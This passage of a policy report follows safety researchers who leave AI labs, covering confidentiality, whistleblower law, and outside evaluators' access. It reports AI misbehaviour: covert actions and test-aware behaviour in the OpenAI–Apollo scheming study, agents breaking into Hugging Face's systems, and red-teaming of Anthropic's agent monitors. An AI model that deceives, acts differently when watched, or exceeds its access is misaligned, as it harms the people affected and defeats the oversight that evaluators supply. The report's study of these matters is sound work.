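None of these studies covers moves from companies to universities or nonprofits, the kind most relevant here. Azoulay and colleagues left out scientists who went from universities to industry, and the chip engineers moved between companies. Research on professors with industry experience is closer to this case, but it measures their output rather than the flow of knowledge.

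Dietz and Bozeman (2005), in *Academic Careers, Patents, and Productivity*, studied the CVs of 1,200 scientists and engineers at US university research centres. Those who had spent more of their careers in industry tended to have more patents. Lin and Bozeman (2006) studied a similar group in *Researchers' Industry Experience and Productivity in University–Industry Research Centers* and found that academics who had worked in industry had published fewer papers over their careers but supported more students than those who had not.

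The second result is encouraging if you hope returners will pass on what they learned, since professors train their students more closely than anyone else. But it doesn't show that the students learned anything from industry. Professors with industry experience may just find it easier to raise money from companies. People who choose to spend time in industry also differ from those who don't, and neither study matched them before and after a move.

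Recent studies of AI careers by Akcigit and colleagues and by Jurowetzki and colleagues did not measure whether employers learn from the people who leave them.

### How far this applies to safety researchers

Chip companies had a commercial reason to disclose their inventions, because they had to publish an invention to patent it. Frontier labs protect much of their work by keeping it secret. A lab could change an internal test because of a former employee's paper and never publish anything that cites the paper. Counting citations would miss this kind of influence, which matters most. The problem is less severe for safety research than for the labs' other research, because much of what they still publish is about safety.

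The field is also small, and many of its members already know each other. Corredoira and Rosenkopf would treat San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and Berkeley, the home of METR and ARC, as one metropolitan area. If their finding about distance holds, a researcher who moves across the bay may add little to existing contacts, while a move to Toronto or New York could matter more. Their other models support that finding only weakly, so it is tentative.

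Close connections also make it hard to find controls. A group without lab alumni may still share an office with lab staff, get money from the same funder or employ the leaver's former colleagues. If knowledge reaches that group too, the comparison will understate the effect of the move.

Some safety researchers leave after a public quarrel, but the chip and medical studies average over all kinds of departures. A researcher who accuses a lab of recklessness may lose the conversations through which knowledge gets back to the lab. However, a dispute with management doesn't always end friendships with colleagues, as Kokotajlo's case shows. Former colleagues may read a critic's work more closely than a stranger's, although the lab might not want to cite it.

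The older studies may understate how much knowledge flows back to AI labs from safety researchers who leave. Knowledge flowed back to the chip companies that engineers left, even though those companies competed with the engineers' new employers. A university or nonprofit does not sell a rival model, so a lab has less commercial reason to discourage contact with it. Confidentiality agreements limit what either side can say, but they also bound many of the chip engineers.

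### A study that could be run

A study of safety researchers would start with a list of everyone who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind for a university or nonprofit since 2021. CVs and announcements would give fairly exact dates for each move. Corredoira and Rosenkopf had to infer the dates of inventors' moves from patents, and the gap between an inventor's last patent at the old company and first patent at the new one averaged more than four years.

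Each group that a leaver joined or founded would need a control group of similar size, working on the same topic and preferably in the same city. The lab would need to have cited both groups about equally before the move. Groups that had recently written papers with the lab could not serve as controls. New organisations have no earlier record, so for founders it would be better to track citations to their own work.

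Citations by other labs provide a further check. If a researcher moves from OpenAI to a university and only OpenAI starts citing the new group more, the personal connection is a plausible reason, but the group has probably just become better known if Anthropic and Google DeepMind cite it more too. This check would be especially useful for METR, because every frontier lab has reason to read its work.

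The researchers should measure more than citations in papers. Labs also refer to outside work in their safety frameworks and in the reports they publish with new models, and these references can reveal real influence, as Anthropic's acknowledgement of ARC Evals does. The researchers could also count joint papers and look for specific tests or rules that a lab adopted after a leaver's group proposed them. To measure influence in the other direction, they could check whether members of the new group who had never worked at the lab began to use the lab's methods.

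Interviewers could ask lab staff about things publications miss, such as how they first heard about a piece of outside work and whether they would have found it without knowing the author. Interviewers should ask the same questions about work from the control groups, because people asked only about a former colleague may exaggerate that person's importance.

The main obstacle to a similar study of safety researchers is the small number of cases. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 AGI safety staff had left OpenAI by August 2024, and many departing safety researchers go to other companies rather than to universities or nonprofits. All three labs together might provide the 30 or so pairs needed to detect an effect as large as the one Corredoira and Rosenkopf found, but that would be too few to compare friendly departures with hostile ones, or nearby moves with distant ones.

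## What contracts and the passage of time hold back

Safety researchers learn much that frontier labs never publish, and contracts and trade-secret law limit how much of it they can share at a university or nonprofit. Chip engineers who changed jobs, by contrast, could talk freely about anything their old employers had patented. The information safety researchers can share may also be out of date.

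### What binds a researcher who leaves

| Restriction | Usual legal basis | Effect on a university or nonprofit job |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Contract | Applies in full, often with no end date |
| Trade-secret law | In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws | Applies in full, even without a contract |
| Promise not to criticise the company | Contract, often signed in return for severance pay | Applies in full to anyone who signed |
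| Equity | The company's share plan | The leaver loses unvested shares, and unsold ones can create a conflict of interest |
| Notice period | Employment contract | Can delay any new job |
| Ban on joining competitors | Employment contract, where local law allows it | Seldom applies, because few universities or nonprofits compete with labs |

Confidentiality agreements affect the most people. OpenAI (2026) allows raising concerns, but its agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets. The full policy also treats taking documents out of OpenAI's computer systems as theft, unless the law protects the person who does it (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher who moves to a nonprofit therefore has to leave behind test questions, code and results, and rebuild what they can from memory. The policy also bars new staff from using a former employer's confidential documents at OpenAI.

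Trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not cover an employee's general skill. A tester can tell new colleagues that models often score too low because testers gave them poor tools, but the exact tools and settings that raised an unreleased model's score might be a trade secret. Much of what evaluators know falls between these examples, and few nonprofits could afford a court case to determine whether it is protected.

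The law on non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise an employer, is less settled. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, a US government agency, ruled that employers could not put these clauses in severance agreements (Steinhorn and Scorah, 2023, *Laid-off workers are calling out their former employers on social media*). The law behind the ruling does not cover managers, and more than a year later OpenAI was still asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company.

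Labs pay staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period. Someone who leaves early loses the unvested part wherever they go next. A rival lab can offer new shares to replace it, but a university can't, so vesting discourages moves to universities more than moves between labs.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell until the company arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange, and former employees may be reluctant to annoy the company before then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic hoped to list as early as mid-October, while OpenAI's plans had slipped towards 2027. A listing makes shares easier to sell, but an evaluator who keeps them still has a financial interest in the company they are judging.

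Bans on joining competitors matter mainly at Google DeepMind, because it is based in London and British courts enforce such bans if they are reasonable. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all of them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that some senior DeepMind researchers face a year of "garden leave", in which they stay on the payroll without working. Google defends its terms as standard. Someone on garden leave is still DeepMind's employee and may need its consent to start teaching, even though a university is not a competitor.

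### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company. According to a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, they also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned as pay.

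Kokotajlo refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. This made it harder to believe that he had not known, although his signature does not prove he had read the clause.

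On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. Non-solicitation terms typically stop people from recruiting former colleagues, so the promise matters to anyone who wants to staff a new nonprofit with them.

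OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for agreements where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees, so some may still be barred from criticising the company.

The confidentiality agreements stayed in force. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that these agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few specifics. In the newspaper article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft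 denied. Outsiders could not tell whether the agreements kept the signers from saying more or whether they had nothing worse to report.

### What other labs ask for

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though its terms were milder. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, and had begun removing them that June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

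A reader disputed the word "unclear", having seen agreements that plainly forbade any mention of the clause. McCandlish replied in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that people could now talk about such agreements, and that he was not denying Anthropic had ever offered them. Anthropic would still honour its own obligations under mutual agreements. Most of Anthropic's former staff, like most of OpenAI's, can therefore criticise their old employer but not reveal its secrets.

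Much less is public about what Google DeepMind asks of departing staff, apart from its bans on joining competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight AI companies on whether they explicitly stated that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could not block safety reports. One company scored 10, two scored 7 and the other five scored zero. A zero may only mean that a company had not published its policy, but a departing employee would still have no written assurance.

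### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. In two years there he worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, wrote one of the first AI safety cases, and tried to improve the company's internal transparency. His resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, was mostly warm, but he wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

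In a footnote to that remark, he mentions two documents he wrote at the company, one about how to plan for dangerous and uncertain futures and another called "Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability". He says he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevent it. He does not say whether he asked Anthropic for permission, so the footnote isn't evidence that the company refused.

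Judging by their titles, neither document is mainly about how to build a model. A nonprofit that studies how labs govern themselves could probably learn more from the second than from Sharma's letter. The confidentiality agreements still cover the second document, because they apply to internal documents whether or not a competitor could profit from them. Sharma would have faced the same restriction in a university research post.

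Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at Anthropic. He left in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

His warning is more credible because he gave up the shares to make it. He still holds equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which could give him a reason to criticise Anthropic, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

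Coxon could say all this without revealing secrets because it was opinion and general description. Some people still at Anthropic did the same. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Current terms evidently allow blunt opinions but leave much less room for sharing the internal evidence that outsiders would need to check them.

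### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, overrides some of these contracts. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting some dangers and violations, or use a contract to prevent the report. Covered employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many safety researchers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

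The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. All employees, covered or not, can report a breach of the law, such as a large developer making a materially false statement about how it follows its safety framework.

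SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. Earlier drafts were broader, and the San Francisco Public Press found that the final text omits many job roles. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent, because once the employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

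The main uncertainty for lab alumni is whether SB 53 still applies to them. Its whistleblower section mentions employees but not former employees. A contract they signed while employed might fall under the ban, but a court may have to decide. OpenAI's policy is clearer for people in the European Union, where it protects former employees, as EU law requires. EU law can also protect disclosures to the media or civil society groups, but only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

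A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would explicitly cover former employees and contractors. It would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

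Congress could also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set federal safety rules for the most capable models. According to the office of one of the bill's authors, those rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Whether lab staff gained or lost would depend on which whistleblower protections came with the federal rules.

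Even the federal whistleblower bill would not help a researcher who only wants to teach what they know. Suppose a former lab employee knows a better way to check whether a model is hiding an ability. Explaining it to a colleague at METR reveals no danger or breach of the law, and METR is not a public authority, so SB 53 does not apply and the researcher is still bound by the confidentiality agreement. If the same person had learned, while still employed, that the lab had skipped a test its safety framework required, SB 53 would have protected a report to the attorney general, but not a blog post about the skipped test or a call to METR.

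This leaves a gap when knowledge about methods also bears on safety. If a lab finds that a test used by many nonprofits misses dangerous behaviour, the nonprofits need to know. But the flaw may be too indirect to count as a catastrophic risk, and a report to the attorney general might not reach the nonprofits. Current staff also have reason to be careful about informal warnings, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 partly over contact with METR.

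OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. The objection is weak against SB 53, because an attorney general does not compete with the labs. It would be much stronger against a right to share methods with any university or nonprofit, because some of the students may later work for a rival.

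### How inside knowledge ages

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly inside knowledge of an AI lab loses its value. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, offers a clue: it reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind presumably thinks that competitors gain much less from those results after six months. The embargo is only a rough guide, because a lab can also keep its most valuable findings secret permanently.

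Knowledge of particular models goes out of date fastest. METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months until early 2025. If that rate had continued, the time horizon would have grown about ninefold in the 22 months from February 2025 to December 2026. Someone who left in February 2025 never worked with anything close to the current models, so their sense of what a model can and can't do is a poor guide now.

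Internal plans go out of date about as quickly. Knowing who was supposed to approve a launch at OpenAI in early 2025 is of little use after the company's reorganisations in 2026.

Written safety rules last longer, but they change too. A July report from the Future of Life Institute, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), found that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. A researcher who describes the rules they worked under may therefore make a lab sound more cautious than it is now.

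Knowledge of how people make decisions should last for years, because it depends more on incentives than on any one model. This includes knowing what happens to a test when the launch date is already fixed, or whether staff put objections in writing. Knowledge of how tests go wrong should also last. For example, testers can mistake a poor set-up for a weak model, or assume that a result from an early version holds for the one the company releases. The inventors Singh and Agrawal studied kept using their earlier ideas for years after changing employers, although their fields moved more slowly than AI.

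A fact stops being a trade secret once it becomes public or loses its commercial value, but a confidentiality agreement can continue to cover an old internal document that the lab has never published. As a result, some technical details can be shared once they hardly matter, while papers like Sharma's, which may still be useful in five years, can remain confidential.

### What someone who left in early 2025 could still say

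A hypothetical researcher who tested OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities and moved to a university in February 2025 could tell a journalist nothing current about how strong OpenAI's unreleased models are. The researcher could say how large the gap between internal and public models used to be, if OpenAI has since disclosed it, but the gap may be very different now.

A state official might ask a former OpenAI researcher whether the company's safety framework would stop a dangerous release. The researcher worked under the December 2023 version and can't say how OpenAI applies the one that replaced it in April 2025. They can suggest questions, such as who decides that a model has crossed a threshold and whether anyone can overrule the testers, but the official would have to put those to OpenAI or to someone who left more recently.

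The researcher would be most useful to a nonprofit designing a new test. They could review the plan and warn that the scoring program is easy to fool, or that a model with better tools would probably pass. These warnings draw on general skill, so the researcher can give them without naming a model or revealing a secret. They could also advise an auditor on which records to request, even if the records' names and formats have changed.

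Coxon told Axios that models knowing when someone is testing them is now "just a daily fact" of the work. A tester who left in early 2025 had much less experience of this, so they may assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as outside it, and recommend a design that worked well then but would give false reassurance today.

Confidentiality also makes good advice less persuasive. Anyone could claim that launch dates cut testing short. An account of a particular launch, with the dates and the tests that staff dropped, would be far more convincing, but the agreement is likely to forbid it. The researcher's new colleagues have to decide how much to trust someone who can't show them the evidence.

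Duvenaud and Brundage both left their labs in October 2024, so their first-hand knowledge is slightly older than this researcher's. The age of that knowledge matters less for Duvenaud's work on gradual disempowerment than it would for testing a new model. AVERI relies mostly on knowledge that lasts, such as which claims an auditor should check. METR depends more on recent recruits like Benton. Much of what such people know about a lab's models could be out of date by the end of the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

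## How lab staff and outside bodies keep talking

Former lab staff can stay current only if they still hear from people inside. The channels range from private messages to embedded evaluation, in which an outside assessor works inside a lab with some of an employee's access. A lab can close nearly all of these channels, some much more easily than others.

### From private messages to contracted tests

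People can use private messages to warn that a test is broken, pass on a rumour about a launch or give a frank opinion of a draft. Confidentiality agreements still bind the sender, but nobody checks the message before it is sent. Either person can end the exchange by not replying, and an employer can end it by forbidding or punishing such contact. Private messages depend on personal ties more than any other channel does, because few employees would confide doubts about an unreleased model to a stranger.

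Lab staff and outside researchers can exchange ideas without having worked for the same company. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for labs to agree not to build models that reason for longer without writing down their steps. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which researchers read to find out what a model is trying to do. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to the draft in an internal Slack channel used by about two dozen people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company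 secrets before sharing it.

A joint paper conveys less information than a private conversation because each author's employer can hold back a result or the whole paper, but a published paper reaches far more people. In 2025 Balesni, then at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation in London, and Tomek Korbak, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, led a paper arguing that developers should preserve readable chains of thought. Its co-authors included senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Balesni and Korbak both later joined OpenAI and kept their outside contacts, so researchers who move into labs, like those who leave, can create ties between lab staff and outside bodies.

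Two organisations can also agree to write a paper together, so that contact doesn't depend on any one friendship. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports joint work with Apollo Research on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The two organisations trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though some of the drop may have occurred because the models recognised a test and behaved better. Apollo could not have run the experiment alone, since only OpenAI could retrain o3 in this way.

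Workshops fall between messages and papers in formality. Lab employees can present what their employer has cleared, then say more during breaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has held alignment workshops for lab researchers and academics since 2023. The organisers decide whom to invite, and a lab can stop its staff from attending. Newcomers can attend without knowing anyone at a lab, though a contact there probably helps them get invited. Workshops may matter most for introducing people who later write to each other.

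An adviser may see internal plans, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement, and can tell the lab what outsiders would think of the plans. Hadfield advised OpenAI in this way for five years while teaching in Toronto. The lab picks its advisers and can stop consulting them, so the role tends to go to people it already knows and trusts. Board members are harder to shut out because they need information to do their job and removing one is formal and visible.

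Contracted tests rely on a written agreement instead of personal ties. The lab gives an outside body access to a model, usually before release, and the outside body reports what it found. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and said that assessors of o3 received early versions as well as the final candidates for release.

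Labs can also share unpublished documents with outside bodies. In 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a version containing five passages left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect changes that the updated review already took into account. If METR's first review prompted those changes, an outside body altered what a lab tells the public about its risks. In a separate project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

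Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A lab can also quietly end contact with a contracted tester by not commissioning another test.

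Another weakness is that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then, the lab may have used the model internally for months, and much of the danger may lie in how the lab monitors the model rather than in the model itself. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

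### The METR investigation and the dismissals at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, led to an unusual outside investigation. Greenblatt publicly called for one, and OpenAI agreed to work with METR. People inside OpenAI disagreed about the scope. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical contact with the investigators.

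METR sent two of its staff and contracted Greenblatt to help read the records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

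Despite its limits, the report was influential. METR published it in late August, and the public learned from it how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Coxon, who was still at Anthropic, told The Wall Street Journal that the report had shocked him, and he resigned days later. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar commitment.

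On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, at the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same hour.

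Each of them describes a slightly different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Associated Press (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets. Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

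All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. METR has since hired him.

The three researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, then posted it publicly. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with peers elsewhere. In the letter, as Mowshowitz quotes it, they also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They feared that their dismissals had already made former colleagues less willing to speak.

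OpenAI rejects their explanation. On 9 October it said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after finding they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report on KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear.

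Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, though it may have legal reasons for this, and the researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as punished for their principles. But both sides accept that staff discussed safety with an outsider on an app the company could not monitor. Korbak also wrote to Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack, which leaves the employer a record that disappearing messages do not. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but a company looking for a leak could easily see them as concealment.

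The case also shows how exposed a person can be when they talk to the same outsider both officially and privately. Korbak had a formal role and a reason to talk to Greenblatt, but no written rule told him which conversations were safe. His report that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties is second-hand but easy to believe. A researcher with no official role in working with outsiders has even less protection.

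### Anthropic's terms for METR

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic announced a much more formal arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their own evidence and conclusions.

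The six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Staff no longer need a personal friendship to tell METR about a problem, or have to wonder whether a message will get them fired.

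The exceptions to METR's access are customer data, communications protected by legal privilege, and details of the architecture of Anthropic's models, meaning how their internal parts fit together. The first two have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, but the third matters more. Balesni and Korbak had warned OpenAI about new architectures that could make models harder to understand, and METR could not directly inspect such a design at Anthropic. It could still read a model's chain of thought and test whether it accurately describes what the model is doing. Anthropic says it withholds architectural details because they are especially likely to leak.

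METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organizations defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This right is useful because a lab that redacts too much risks well-informed public criticism.

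The terms probably came from hard bargaining. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that they disclose any limits on access.

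Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without permission. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

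An embedded evaluator can learn things that outsiders could once learn only by taking a job at a lab. The METR staff can watch how Anthropic's researchers choose tests, argue about results and deal with failures, and so pick up some of the tacit knowledge that lab alumni bring with them. Unlike alumni, they do not have to rely on memories of an old job. If many labs adopted terms like these, evaluation organisations would have less need to hire people straight from the labs.

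### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first embedded assessors. Depending on the task, their access may include saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible, according to a list from OpenAI quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

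| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on whom they can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring |
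| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its aim as finding out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

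Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz reproduces these terms. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records showed nothing useful, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

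There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published rumour could do unfair damage. The rule about approaching OpenAI first is harder to defend. The employee with the most worrying information may be someone the company did not approve, and that person cannot tell Apollo anything substantial without OpenAI finding out. After the October dismissals, few people would take that risk. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request a statement about anything they learn informally.

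Apollo can publicly explain the conditions of its work, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages a model to undermine its developer and another on testing, internal use and detection.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the limits of Transluce's agreement with the company. Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and received. OpenAI must approve participating Transluce staff, and it covers computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI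 Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. A longer assessment with broader access should follow in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines and repeat its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz compares the role of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, to contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is the lab's own staff, so its job differs from that of an assessor who reports to the public.

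Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

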